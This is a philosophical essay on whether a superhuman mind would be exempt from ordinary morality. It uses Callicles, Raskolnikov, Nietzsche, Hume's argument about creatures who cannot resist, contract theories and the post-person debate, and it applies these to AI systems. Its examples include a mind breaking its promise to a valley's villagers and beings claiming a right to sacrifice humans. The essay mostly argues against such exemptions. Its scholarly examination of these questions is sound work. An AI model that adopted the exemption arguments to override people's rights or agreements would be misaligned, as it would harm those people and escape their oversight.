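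Socrates' reply about strength works against a talented aristocrat, whom a crowd can overpower, but not against a mind that could overpower the crowd. The remaining objection would be that winning does not make the winner right. Callicles perhaps had reason to suspect this, since his examples of natural justice include the Persian invasions of Scythia and Greece, both of which failed. A superhuman mind would have more difficulty answering the question of what the superior should have more of. In Aristotle's example, the better flute player deserves the better flute, but his skill would not entitle him to better food. Similarly, a mind can reason better than all of humanity without having any better use for humanity's food and land.

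Socrates' refutations target Callicles' claims about virtue and pleasure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether someone could rebuild Callicles' theory of natural justice without those claims. Plato also wanted a superior few, his philosopher rulers, to govern, so he and Callicles disagree mainly about what makes people superior and what ruling is for. One way to repair Callicles' view would be to have the superior man serve something more impressive than his appetites.

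### Raskolnikov's extraordinary people

In *Crime and Punishment*, Dostoevsky gives a theory of this kind to Raskolnikov, a poor former student. Raskolnikov has killed an old pawnbroker with an axe, and then her half-sister Lizaveta, who walked in on him. Porfiry, the investigator, has read Raskolnikov's article on crime and gets him to explain it.

Raskolnikov, in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, says that a law of nature divides people into two classes. Ordinary people populate and preserve the world, and have a duty to obey. Extraordinary people have something new to say and move the world forward. They have an "inner right" to step over obstacles, including other people's lives, but only if their idea requires it. He argues that if Newton had needed to kill a hundred people to make his discoveries known, he would have had a duty to do so, but would not have been entitled to steal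 in the market every day. He also says that lawgivers such as Solon and Napoleon were all criminals, because they had to break old laws to make new ones.

The Newton example does not support an exemption for superior people. If the discoveries were worth a hundred lives, a clerk who found the only copy of the manuscript would have the same duty as Newton. A purpose important enough to justify killing would justify it for anyone able to serve it, as with the ambulance. Raskolnikov can conclude that only a special class of people is exempt only by assuming that nobody else has such purposes.

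Porfiry asks how to tell extraordinary people from ordinary ones, and suggests that the extraordinary might wear a uniform. He imagines a young man who takes himself for a future lawgiver, needs money for his great enterprise and begins to remove obstacles. Raskolnikov admits that ordinary people often make this mistake, but says that they never get very far and that society has prisons. When Porfiry asks whether he saw himself as a little extraordinary while writing the article, he answers, "Quite possibly." What most disturbs his friend Razumihin is that the theory lets a man's own conscience approve of bloodshed, which he finds more terrible than official permission to kill. One reason to agree is that other people set the limits of official permission.

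The novel discredits the theory by following someone who tries to live by it. Raskolnikov cannot settle on a reason for killing. When he confesses to Sonia, the young woman who later follows him to Siberia, he first says that he wanted money for his studies and to spare his mother. He then says that he was vain and spiteful, that he wanted to dare, and finally that he had to find out whether he was "a louse like everybody else or a man". His own theory doesn't justify this last reason, because it allows killing for the sake of an idea, and he killed to learn whether he was the sort of person who may kill. He also realises that worrying over whether Napoleon would have done it showed that he was not like Napoleon.

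Even in prison Raskolnikov is ashamed of having failed, not of having killed. He reasons that other men who seized power were right because they succeeded, and that he was wrong because he did not. But if success decides who was right, nobody can know when he kills whether he has the right to do it. Later, in a fever, Raskolnikov dreams of a plague whose victims each believe that they alone have the truth. They cannot agree about good and evil, so they slaughter one another. In the dream, the delusion that Porfiry had worried about in one young man spreads across the world. Raskolnikov changes only when he recognises, without being argued into it, that he loves Sonia.

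A supporter of the theory could say that Raskolnikov was ordinary, as he himself comes to suspect, and that a real Newton would be different. The novel does not rule this out, but it shows that someone can sincerely hold the theory, wrongly apply it to himself and kill two people as a result.

### Nietzsche on masters and higher types

People often attribute a bolder version of Raskolnikov's theory to Nietzsche. *Beyond Good and Evil* describes two basic types of morality that he found throughout history, often mixed, sometimes within one person. In master morality, a ruling group calls its own qualities "good" and whatever it despises "bad". Under it, a noble man has duties only to his peers and may treat everyone below him as he sees fit. He may well help the unfortunate, but more from an excess of power than from pity. Slave morality comes from the oppressed, who call the masters they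 fear "evil" and praise pity, patience and humility, which make a hard life bearable.

Much of this is description, but Nietzsche also favors aristocracy. He writes that a healthy aristocracy accepts "with good conscience" the sacrifice of a vast number of people, whom it must reduce to slaves and instruments. He also thinks that every advance of the human type so far has come from an aristocratic society. These passages count against reading him as a harmless advocate of self-development.

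Nietzsche does not reject all morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he objects to having one morality for everyone because he thinks it harms the few who are capable of greatness. He believes that great achievements require great suffering, and that a future Beethoven raised in a culture that treats suffering as simply bad and comfort as the goal will learn these values and may waste his energy avoiding pain. This claim about the influence of culture may be false. Even if it is true, it does not give great people a licence to kill, since Beethoven could have all the solitude and hardship he needed without harming anyone.

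On the same reading, Nietzsche does not regard his own values as objectively true, though some scholars disagree. If that reading is right, he cannot be claiming, as Raskolnikov does, that higher people have an objective right to an exemption. He also has no political programme and does not invite every reader to become a higher type, because he thinks a person's largely fixed constitution determines what that person values and does.

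Nietzsche's Übermensch, or superman, appears mainly in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, where Zarathustra's comparison of man with the ape makes it easy to mistake the Übermensch for a more intelligent successor to humanity. The idea almost disappears from Nietzsche's later work, which describes "higher men" instead. His favourite examples are Goethe, Beethoven, Napoleon and himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies five traits in these men. They are solitary and treat others as means or obstacles. They take on heavy responsibilities for the sake of one unifying project. They are resilient in sickness and misfortune, they would gladly live the same life again for ever, and they revere themselves.

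Superior intelligence is not one of the five traits. Nietzsche called Kant a "catastrophic spider" despite his formidable intellect. A mind could reason and understand better than any human and still have no project, no hardship to overcome and no attitude towards itself. John comes closer because he has a great task and accepts pain, but the pleading look he gives the narrator counts against him, since Nietzsche says the noble man needs nobody's approval.

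The philosopher Thomas Hurka finds in Nietzsche a principle he calls maximax, that the lifetime excellence of the single most perfect individual matters most. The opposite principle, John Rawls's maximin, is to judge an arrangement by how the worst-off fare under it. Human admirers of maximax tend to imagine themselves near the top. But if a superhuman mind had the right kind of excellence, the losses of all humans, even Goethe and Beethoven, would hardly count.

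### Judging one's own case

Raskolnikov and John both judge themselves superior, and both stand to gain from that judgment. Aristotle remarks that sick doctors call in other doctors because they do not trust their judgment of their own case. Raskolnikov, who is himself a false claimant, thinks such people do little damage.

A defender can reply that a being without peers has nobody to vouch for it, so requiring approval from equals would disqualify even a truly superior being. This is a fair point about ability, although ordinary people could still test much of that ability, for instance by checking the being's predictions. But the claimant must show both that it is superior and that its superiority exempts it from common morality, and brilliant predictions support only the first claim. People can also judge how a mind treats them without being its equal, just as a guest, in Aristotle's example,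 judges a feast better than the cook does.

In Aristotle's version, the ruler's subjects recognise his superiority and obey him gladly. Whether this is safer than letting him judge his own superiority depends on how he wins their agreement. The colonists in *Odd John* had persuaded the islanders that they were gods, so the islanders gladly lay down on the pyre.

### Differences of degree

The exemption claim usually needs a sharp break between superior and ordinary people, and its supporters have trouble finding one. Raskolnikov admits that his two classes have countless subdivisions. He guesses that one person in ten thousand is born with some independence of mind, that there is one genius among millions, and that the greatest appear once in many thousands of millions. These estimates describe gradual differences, with no clear point at which a right to kill would begin. Aristotle believed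 that non-Greeks were more slavish by nature than Greeks, and Asians more so than Europeans, so he could mistake differences of custom and power for differences of nature.

Differences of degree can still matter morally. A child becomes an adult gradually, yet adults may vote and small children may not. The gap between a superhuman mind and the cleverest human might be far wider than any gap between humans. But an adult's greater ability gives her the authority to set a child's bedtime, not the right to use the child for her own ends. If anything, she owes the child more care than she owes another adult. A wide gap in ability may therefore change what one party owes the other without ending the obligation.

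A mind that exempts itself from common morality because it is far above humans would have to grant the same exemption to any mind equally far above it, and such a mind may appear. The Meta-Golden Rule, which Vinge credited to I. J. Good, relies on this reasoning. It tells people to treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. A noble of Nietzsche's kind might calmly accept that a greater mind would be exempt too. His position would be consistent, but it would give everyone below the top a reason to resist the principle that superiority justifies exemption.

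### Ability and responsibility

In ordinary life, people escape blame because they lack understanding or ability. When a toddler leaves a gate open, people blame the adult who was with him rather than the toddler. A strong swimmer who watches a child drown is more to blame than a bystander who cannot swim. By the same standard, a mind that foresaw the results of its actions better than any human could would have at least as many duties as a human and fewer excuses for neglecting them.

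Defenders of the exemption might agree that a superhuman mind has heavier responsibilities, but say it owes them to something greater than people. John feels responsible for his task, and Nietzsche's higher men look for burdens. But having one duty does not remove another. A surgeon close to a great discovery still may not take a hospital porter's kidney without his consent.

A better defence is that many moral rules exist because people are fallible. We forbid individuals to kill for the greater good partly because those who try it are so often wrong about what is good or whether killing is necessary. A mind that did not make such mistakes might not need the rule. This argument is probably right about some rules, such as the rule that a judge should not hear her own case. But ordinary people cannot tell which minds are free of such mistakes, and they need to know what to expect from them.

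The rule against murder protects the victim as well as guarding against bad judgment. When Smithson stood under the drainpipe with John above him, he had a claim to his own life, and better foresight on John's part would not have weakened it. A defender of exemption could defeat that claim only by showing that Smithson counted for less than John.

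## Justice toward those who cannot resist

A superior being might also excuse its treatment of ordinary people by saying that justice is an arrangement among beings who can help or hurt one another, and that ordinary people can do neither to it. It could make this argument without claiming that its victims count for less. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known version in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751).

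In *Of Justice*, Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among human beings, so weak in body and mind that they can never resist. However badly we provoke them, they cannot "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concludes that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us at all. They could own nothing that we wanted for ourselves, and only our compassion would limit what we did to them.

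Hume uses "humanity" to mean a concern for the happiness of others that expects nothing in return. He uses "justice" more narrowly than most people do now, to mean chiefly respect for property and the keeping of promises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he thinks that people constructed the rules of justice together because natural kindness would not have produced them. He would still think it wrong to kill one of the weak creatures for fun, because it would be cruel, but he would not call it unjust.

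### Why Hume thinks justice needs equals

Hume reaches this result by asking when rules of property would be useful. If nature gave everyone all they could want, nobody would divide things up, just as nobody owns the air. If people cared for strangers as much as for themselves, fences and contracts would be pointless. At the other extreme, people in a shipwreck grab whatever will keep them afloat without asking whose it is, and a good man who falls among ruffians arms himself with any sword he can find. Justice is useful between these extremes, where goods are scarce but not desperately so, and where people favour their own families but can see the advantages of fair dealing. The American philosopher John Rawls later called such conditions "the circumstances of justice". He included among them that people's powers are similar enough that none can dominate the rest.

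Hume's argument about the weak creatures then runs as follows:

1. Rules of justice bind people only where keeping them is useful.
2. They are useful because people who take from one another suffer for it, through retaliation, insecurity and lost trade.
3. Taking from creatures who cannot resist costs the strong nothing.
4. So rules that protected such creatures from the strong would be useless, and would bind nobody.

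Hume's conclusion follows only if "useful" means useful to the strong. When air is plentiful, property in air is useless to everyone. A rule against robbing the weak creatures would be useless only to the robbers, and it would greatly benefit the creatures. Hume bases justice on public utility, so he has to leave the creatures out of the public. He does so because he thinks society requires some degree of equality. But these creatures live among humans and understand and obey orders, so it is hard to see what keeps them out of society except their weakness.

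Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, argues that justice for Hume requires mutual dependence rather than equal strength. Many animals are stronger than people, yet Hume still places them outside justice. He also excludes a race of solitary beings who can each survive and reproduce alone, and who might be perfectly equal but have no use for one another. Cruise illustrates mutual dependence with Hume's example of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, and neither will give it without some assurance of getting help back, so both gain from a practice of keeping promises. The weak creatures fall outside justice because only they could gain from dealing with us. This reading fits Hume's text better than one based on equal strength, but it would not help people living beside a mind that needed nothing from them.

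### Humans as the weaker species

Hume's argument does not require the strong party to be human. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reports that the political philosopher Brian Barry applied it to a meeting between humanity and a species with advanced technology. Barry thought that, on Hume's theory, justice would lapse at once, even among human beings. The claim about justice among human beings probably goes too far. Hume says that the weaker creatures could hold no property against their masters, but humans in that position would still have scarce goods and quarrelsome neighbours, so rules of property would be as useful among them as before.

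Hume's argument applies only to minds that are powerful as well as intelligent. Beresford's prodigy could not defend himself against a clergyman, so Hume would still hold him to the rules of justice despite his intellect. Six powers could send warships against John, but the islanders he sent to the pyre could not resist him at all. Hume would therefore have to say that John would have acted unjustly if he had robbed the British but acted only inhumanely when he killed the islanders, which few people would accept.

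A mind might escape the circumstances of justice without being superhuman. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) consider AI systems with roughly human abilities that could copy themselves easily, last indefinitely, and run on electricity and computing power instead of food. Such systems might be able to cooperate with humans on fair terms but have no need to.

If Hume is right, ordinary people could expect a humane superhuman mind not to hurt them needlessly, and perhaps to relieve their suffering. They would have no right to keep their homes or savings, hold the mind to its promises, or take part in its decisions. If it took something from them, they could appeal to its pity, but it would owe them no compensation.

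### A promise about a valley

Suppose a superhuman mind asks the people of a valley to give up their grazing on a nearby ridge, where it wants to build. In return it promises to leave the valley alone for thirty years, and they agree. Five years later it finds that the valley would be a better site.

A mind guided by humanity alone would ask how the villagers would fare. It might build them better houses elsewhere, move the school and the graves, and wait until after the harvest. If it could make them at least as happy as before, it would have done all that humanity requires. The promise would matter only because breaking it would upset the villagers, and a clever enough mind could probably soothe them. If it could not, it might break the promise anyway, because, as Zagorac observes, Hume's humanity does not require the strong to put the interests of the weak ahead of their own.

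A mind bound by justice would have to ask first, because the valley belongs to the villagers and the mind has given its word. The villagers could refuse because they like the view, or they could name a price. If the mind took the valley without their consent, it would wrong them and owe them redress, even if they ended up happier. Justice has exceptions. Hume, for example, allows the authorities to open private granaries in a shortage. By the same reasoning, the mind might be justified in flooding the valley to save a city from a bursting dam, but not in taking it for a better building site.

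Hume compares benevolence to a wall and justice to a vault, a comparison that Taylor (2015) discusses in *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*. Each kind act does some good by itself, as each stone adds something to a wall. Rules of justice do their good only if people keep them even when doing so causes harm in a particular case, just as a vault stands only if all its stones hold together. Under humanity alone, the villagers would therefore lose the ability to plan. They could not plant an orchard with much confidence, for example, if the land were theirs only until someone thought of a better use for it.

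### Animals, conquered peoples and women

Hume follows his imaginary case with three real ones. He thinks that humans plainly stand in this relation to animals, and leaves it to others to decide how far animals can reason. He says that the great superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" tempted the Europeans to imagine themselves in the same position and to abandon the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He adds that men in many nations have reduced women to a similar slavery, but that women can usually use their charm to break up the men's alliance and win a share of their rights.

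It is unclear whether Hume endorses this reasoning or exposes it. His wording about the conquered peoples suggests that he is exposing it. The word "imagine" implies that the Europeans were wrong about their superiority, and they also abandoned humane treatment, which his theory would require even if they had been right. He also calls men's rule over women a "severe tyranny". But he does not say that either group would have had rights if they had been helpless. In his account, women gain theirs because they can influence men. If the Europeans really had been as superior as they imagined, Hume could have accused them of cruelty but not of injustice.

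In *Hume on Resentment*, Annette Baier (1980) argues that Hume was thinking of women when he added equality to his conditions of justice. His earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* lists only scarcity and limited generosity. It also has a chapter on the special duties of chastity that society imposes on women, which raises the question of whether women were parties to these rules or men made the rules for them. Baier points out that the weak creatures Hume describes can obey, give up possessions and resent their position. They lack only the power to make their masters feel the effects of their resentment. On her most charitable reading, Hume means that rules that serve the interests of the strong cannot be relied on to protect anyone else. He would then be predicting how masters behave, without excusing them.

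Barry (1989), in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, finds the theory impressive as an explanation of when moral limits work in practice. It accounts for victors killing and enslaving the people they defeated, European settlers nearly exterminating native peoples in North America and Australia, and humanity's treatment of animals. But Barry denies that it shows what is just. Someone can therefore think that a superhuman mind would owe people justice and still doubt that they would get it.

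In *The Circumstances of Justice*, Hope (2010) defends Hume against Barry, arguing that Hume's conditions do not assume that justice is a deal for mutual advantage. Zagorac reports that Hope also takes the word "species" to show that Hume saw no gap of this size between human beings. This reading would clear Hume of excusing conquest, but it would not help ordinary people faced with a superhuman mind, which could be the kind of other species Hume describes.

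A subject group is seldom powerless. Taylor notes that oppressed people can make their resentment felt through anger, violence, theft or, at the extreme, suicide. On Baier's account, as Zagorac explains, the border of Hume's society is open, and those who find a way to make their resentment felt can press to have the rules changed. People might press a superhuman mind in this way while it relied on their power stations and factories, but once it could run these itself, they would lose their leverage when they most needed it.

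### How much humanity can protect

Some of Hume's defenders reply that a duty of humanity can be as strict as any duty of justice. Cruise explains that, for Hume, we are obliged to do something if we would disapprove of not doing it once we set aside our personal biases. The philosopher Allen Buchanan worried that views like Hume's would let us use people who contribute nothing to society in experiments on pain, or cast them in bronze as statues. Cruise answers that such acts would be wrong but not unjust, and that we might have strict duties to help the helpless.

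Zagorac is less confident. She argues that people can feel for anyone who suffers but mostly help those close to them, and that Hume does not consider it a vice to do nothing for strangers. Gentle treatment also leaves the inequality in place and lets the strong decide what is good for the weak. She cites the philosopher Michael Ridge's case of space travellers who meet rational beings whose planet faces ecological disaster. The beings understand the danger but refuse to leave, so the travellers move them to another planet by force, convinced that they are doing good.

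Relying on a superhuman mind's humanity is riskier still, because what Hume calls humanity is a human feeling. We feel other people's suffering through sympathy, and we correct our biases by talking until we share a standard. Hume does not think reason alone moves anyone to act, so a mind could understand suffering perfectly and have no motive to prevent it. On Cruise's reading, we could still disapprove of such a mind, but it would not have to care about our disapproval. People would be safe only if the mind had something like human sympathy, and Hume's theory gives no reason to expect that.

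### Bargaining with the strong

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to derive morality from self-interest. He argues that moral rules are the limits on their own behaviour that rational people would agree to because each does better when everyone follows the rules. He accepts that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality of this kind, a result that Hume's critics find intolerable.

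Gauthier's theory of justice excludes those who cannot resist because self-interested bargainers would gain nothing by protecting them. Their inability to sign a contract is not the reason, since Gauthier's agreement is purely hypothetical and nobody signs it, as Eggers notes in *Applied ethics*. *Someone else's shoes*, a review of Barry's work in the London Review of Books, makes the related point that without a moderate equality of powers the stronger could always refuse to cooperate. Ordinary people could be in this position with a superhuman mind. They could understand the terms and would happily accept them, but might have nothing to offer.

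Gauthier's theory has an advantage over an appeal to kindness, since it gives even a completely selfish mind a reason to treat people well as long as it gains from their cooperation. But that reason has little to do with the people themselves. Under this theory, a mind that broke its promise to the people of a valley would be making a mistake only if they were useful to it, and the mistake would be losing good partners.

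### Justice without rough equality

Barry argues that we should test rules by whether they can withstand impartial appraisal, not by whether the strong gain from them. Rawls had proposed an imaginary meeting, the original position, at which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will turn out to be. Barry sees no reason in principle to exclude representatives of all sentient beings, who would not know even their own species. A delegate who might turn out to be either an ordinary person or a superhuman mind would be unlikely to accept rules that let the mind take whatever it wanted.

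Barry himself thinks that imagining oneself as another species adds little. Once we admit that bears suffer when people set dogs on them for sport, we have a reason to condemn the practice without asking what we would want if we were bears. Likewise, a superhuman mind would only need to know what the villagers stood to lose, and it might know this very well. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that an artificial person trained on vast amounts of human writing could probably reason about our standpoint better than we could reason about its standpoint.

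Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also hold that a being's claims on others don't depend on its power. On the view they take from Rawls, anyone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life is a person with valid claims on others. They use this view to argue that some future AI systems could be persons, but it also protects ordinary people, who would keep both capacities however powerful their neighbours became. They do expect what justice requires to change in a society of such different persons. For example, "one person, one vote" is hard to apply to a being that can copy itself.

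Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), objects that Hume's conditions leave out people with disabilities, women and animals. She thinks that social contract theories confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. Baier gives the example of children, who do not make laws but can have rights under them. T. M. Scanlon keeps the idea of agreement but drops the bargaining. He holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. The villagers could reject a principle that let the strong take their homes at will, because of the harm it would do them, and their objection would be just as good if they could not fight.

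Barry, Nussbaum and Scanlon are more convincing than Hume about what the strong owe the weak, since helpless people seem to need the protection of justice most. Cruise concedes that the dispute may be partly about words, because Hume's followers can condemn the same cruelties without calling them unjust. But the valley example shows a real difference, because on Hume's definitions only justice gives the villagers a right to refuse a kind offer. Hume's critics still have to explain why a mind with nothing to fear would respect that refusal.

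### Could humans complain?

Someone might argue that humans would have no right to object if a superhuman mind bred, confined and killed them, because they do the same to animals that cannot resist them. Anyone who argues this assumes that people may not object to being treated under a rule they apply to others, and that the superhuman mind would be applying the same rule.

Even if both assumptions were true, the argument would show only that humans were in no position to complain. A burglar may be in no position to complain when his own house is robbed, but the robbery is still wrong. The argument also treats humanity as a single person, though babies have never harmed an animal and some adults have gone to great trouble to avoid doing so.

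Whether the rule is the same depends on how people justify what they do to animals. If they appeal only to their power, a more powerful mind could do the same. Most would say instead that animals cannot reason about how to behave or keep an agreement. The lecture notes *Contractualism on animals* set out a philosophical version of this reply. If morality is a contract between rational agents, or a set of rules that people seeking free agreement could not reasonably reject, then rational agents have moral standing and animals do not. Ordinary people would still be rational agents beside a superhuman mind, as Hume's weak creatures are.

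Excluding animals from justice because they cannot reason about how to behave would also exclude infants and some people with severe disabilities. Rawls includes infants because they have the potential to develop this capacity, and because no one should be denied justice through bad luck. Barry asks why a monkey or a dog cannot have a representative in the original position if a day-old infant can. Anyone who protects infants for their own sake has already rejected the idea that justice is only for those who can return it.

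Consistency might require people to treat animals better rather than accept bad treatment from superhuman minds. Barry agrees with the philosopher Peter Singer that giving almost any weight to animals' interests would require great changes in farming, diet and research. Hume's "gentle usage" would also rule out much of what people now do in these areas. A superhuman mind that followed Hume exactly would therefore treat people far better than people treat pigs, but it would still deny people any rights against it.

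Anyone who bases full moral protection on rational agency also has to explain why that is the right threshold. A superhuman mind might have some further capacity that humans lack, and claim that only beings with that capacity are owed full protection.

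## Moral status higher than that of persons

Most people think that a person has higher moral status than a mouse, and John's comparison of the sailors with wolves assumes that something could stand above persons in the same way. Philosophers call such a being a post-person. A mind that reasoned better than all of humanity would be superhuman, but it would be a post-person only if its abilities also gave it stronger moral protection than people have. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He finds it at least plausible that killing one of them would be harder to justify than killing one of us.

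Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that moral status can rise with capacity up to a point. They agree, as Powell explains in *The biomedical enhancement of moral status*, that giving a dog the reasoning and self-awareness of a person would raise its status. They disagree about whether a person's status could rise in a similar way.

Robert Nozick raised the possibility of beings with a higher moral status than persons in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He observed that many people seem to hold one moral theory for animals and another for humans. They allow sacrificing an animal whenever the benefit is large enough, but forbid sacrificing a human for the benefit of others. Nozick described a middle position, in which a being may be sacrificed for something higher but never for its equals. He suggested that humans might be in this position without knowing it, because the rule against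 sacrificing them would look absolute as long as they met nothing higher than themselves.

Nozick then imagined visitors from another planet who pass in childhood through every stage of moral development that human psychologists have identified, and afterwards through fourteen more. The visitors say that as adults they can see it is right to sacrifice humans for their sake, but they cannot explain why to anyone at our stage. Nozick pointed out that a later stage is not always a better one, since senility also comes after other stages. He did not decide whether the visitors would be right.

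### Thresholds and degrees

On the threshold model of moral status, a being needs enough of some capacity, such as reason, and having more than enough makes no difference. A driving licence works this way, because someone who barely passes the test may use the same roads as a racing champion. Ordinary adults all meet the threshold and so have full moral status, while mice fall below it. Despite the word "full", the model allows for a higher status with its own threshold, just as lorry drivers have to pass a further test.

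Kant's idea of dignity would rule out a moral status higher than that of persons. He held that everything has either a price, in which case an equivalent can replace it, or a dignity, which is above all price and has no equivalent. Nobody can therefore have more dignity than anyone else, and one person's greater worth cannot make up for the loss of another. Kant attributed dignity to all rational beings, and *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life* infers that synthetic humans with reason would have the same worth as ordinary ones. A superhuman mind would also have dignity, but no more than ordinary people. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant says that not even God may use a human being merely as a means, which rules out Nozick's middle position.

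On the graded model, moral status rises with capacity, so a dog has more than a mouse and a person more than a dog. Shelly Kagan defends a version of this model in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), arguing that the same amount of pain matters more in a being of higher status. He nevertheless gives all people equal status, largely for practical reasons. Differences between people are small compared with the gap between people and animals, and we could not measure them reliably or fairly, so a morality that people can use should ignore them. This reasoning gives little reason to treat people as the equals of a superhuman mind, because that gap would be large and obvious. Kagan accepts that far superior beings would count for more than we do.

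Both models have trouble even with humans and animals. Kagan relies on intuitions about simplified choices between people and animals, and people are not neutral judges of their own superiority. Defenders of the threshold need a capacity that infants and severely impaired humans have and most animals lack, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that no existing account has found one. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* goes further and argues that there is no principled way to combine the equality of persons with their superiority over animals. If so, someone who holds that people are equal in status to a superhuman mind may have to give up ranking people above animals such as mice.

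### Buchanan's moral equality assumption

In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan considers the fear that enhanced people would outrank everyone else. He relies on what he calls the moral equality assumption, that all who have the characteristics sufficient for being a person have the same moral status. He thinks the relevant characteristic is accountability for reasons, meaning the ability to give reasons, ask others for theirs and act on them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

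1. Persons have their high status because they can be accountable for reasons.
2. What matters is whether a being has this ability, not how well it uses it. People already reason with very different skill, and we don't give the better reasoners a higher status.
3. So a being that reasoned far better than we do would be an enhanced person, and not something above a person.

Buchanan can also explain why the ability to understand reasons matters so much. If a being has this ability, we should reason with it instead of steering it like an object, we need special grounds to coerce it, and we can hold it responsible for what it does. It is hard to see what similarly important change would follow from understanding reasons even better. Buchanan also notes that nobody has described a higher threshold. He allows that a failure of imagination does not prove such a threshold impossible, but he finds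 the idea of one unconvincing until somebody says what it would be.

McMahan mostly agrees that having more of the same abilities would not be enough for a higher moral status. But he finds it "too congenial to be true" that there is only one important line, with all animals below it and ordinary people above it alongside any superior beings. People have an obvious interest in this conclusion, so they should examine the argument for it with extra care.

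### Reliable and haphazard moral agents

The philosopher David DeGrazia replied to Buchanan by describing post-persons. In his story, set in 2145, a population has been altering its genes for generations. Its members learn ten or twelve languages and easily notice their own biases. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, judge as well under stress as at leisure, and so rarely fail to do what they think right that they regard such a failure as a psychological disorder. They begin to debate whether ordinary people, who are haphazard moral agents by comparison, share their moral status.

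DeGrazia argues that accountability comes in degrees. A trained dog can learn to come when called and not to bite friends of the family, and a small child can learn not to hit other children, so both are slightly accountable. If a dog has lower status than a person because it is so much less accountable, then post-persons would be as justified in ranking themselves above persons as persons are in ranking themselves above animals. Wilson (2012), who summarises the claim this way in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, objects that it presupposes that the moral equality assumption is false.

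Buchanan answers that even a very clever dog is not accountable for reasons at all. He says the people of 2145 would be more admirable than we are without having a higher status, much as we may admire a saint without thinking it worse to murder her than anyone else. He also objects that if every gain in accountability raises status, there must be countless ranks, including some among human beings, and that if only a large enough gain raises it, DeGrazia has not said how large the gain must be.

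Buchanan seems to be right about the dog, which can obey a rule but cannot ask what the rule is for. If post-persons proposed to use a woman in an experiment, she could ask them to justify it and could find a mistake in their answer. But they might not recognise her question as serious. Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, points out that our standards for what counts as reasoning depend on our way of life. We already refuse to treat children as full reasoners, though they can reason to some extent. Creatures that lived for 100,000 years might think that people cannot sustain a thought long enough to reason properly. This shows how post-persons might come to exclude us, but not that they would be right to, since an argument made too slowly for an impatient listener is still an argument.

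DeGrazia tentatively prefers to give up levels of status. On his Interests Model, every being that can feel has the same status, and differences in treatment come from differences in what each has at stake. If four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can carry only four, the people may throw out the dog because it would lose less by dying, not because it ranks lower. The model explains why cruelty to animals is wrong and gives superhuman minds no higher rank, but it requires large changes in how people treat animals. Thomas Douglas, an Oxford philosopher sympathetic to the model, cautions that disliking the thought of post-persons outranking us is no evidence that they would not.

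### An argument from rocks and sheep

Buchanan infers from the equal moral status of people with different abilities that no difference in ability could affect moral status. Douglas distinguishes two kinds of threshold that would both explain this equality. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in capacity changes a being's status, while above a weak one, moderate improvements change nothing but very large ones might. The difference between a poor human reasoner and a brilliant one could be only moderate. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar compares weak thresholds to a school that sorts students of Spanish into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes, where students in the intermediate class differ in ability but there is still an advanced class above them.

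Agar then explains why nobody has been able to describe the class above persons. If status depends on a kind of reasoning, anyone who fully understood the reasoning that qualifies someone as a post-person could do it, at least badly, and would therefore be a post-person. So ordinary people should expect to be unable to describe the higher standard, whether or not it exists. This weakens Buchanan's complaint that nobody has described it, but gives no reason to believe that it exists.

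Agar's positive argument for a moral status above that of persons is inductive. We know of three levels: rocks, which have no moral status; animals that can feel, such as sheep; and persons. All three come from the small range of minds and mindless things we have met. There is no upper limit to how good practical reasoning could become, so it would be surprising if no level existed above ours. Agar compares this with the argument that intelligent life probably exists elsewhere because the universe is so large. He thinks his own argument is somewhat stronger because it starts from three cases rather than one.

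Agar infers a fourth level of moral status from only three cases, rocks, sheep and persons, and a rock is an odd one to include because having no status is hardly a level of it. The steps also differ in kind. A sheep outranks a rock because it can feel, not because it is better at practical reasoning, and on Buchanan's view a person outranks a sheep because a person is accountable for reasons. If this series continues, the next step should require some new kind of capacity, and more intelligence might not provide one. Hauskeller (2013) makes a related objection in *The moral status of post-persons*. He thinks talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. Rocks, for example, have no status because nothing we do to them can hurt them. On this account, Agar has to say what about post-persons would matter morally in a new way, and cannot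 infer a fourth level just by counting the other three.

McMahan suggests two capacities that supra-persons might have and ordinary people might lack. Many people have thought that humans outrank animals because humans have a strong kind of free will, which lets them make choices that prior causes do not settle. If this kind of free will makes sense, and humans turn out to lack it, supra-persons might have it. They might also experience other people's states of mind directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could be better for moral agency than ordinary empathy. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, takes an example from Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", whose aliens have a language linked to a different experience of time. These examples show that new capacities are conceivable. But feeling another person's pain directly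 sounds more like a reason to expect better behaviour from supra-persons than to protect them more, and McMahan concedes that his speculations prove nothing.

### A rescue at sea

Suppose a ship has sunk and the pilot of a small boat can reach only one of two rafts. One raft carries a woman with forty good years ahead of her, and the other carries a superhuman being with a thousand.

Under Buchanan's single threshold, the superhuman and the ordinary person have the same moral status, so the pilot cannot favour the superhuman on that ground. She might toss a coin or consider how much each would lose. Kant's idea of dignity would also forbid her to treat one as worth more than the other.

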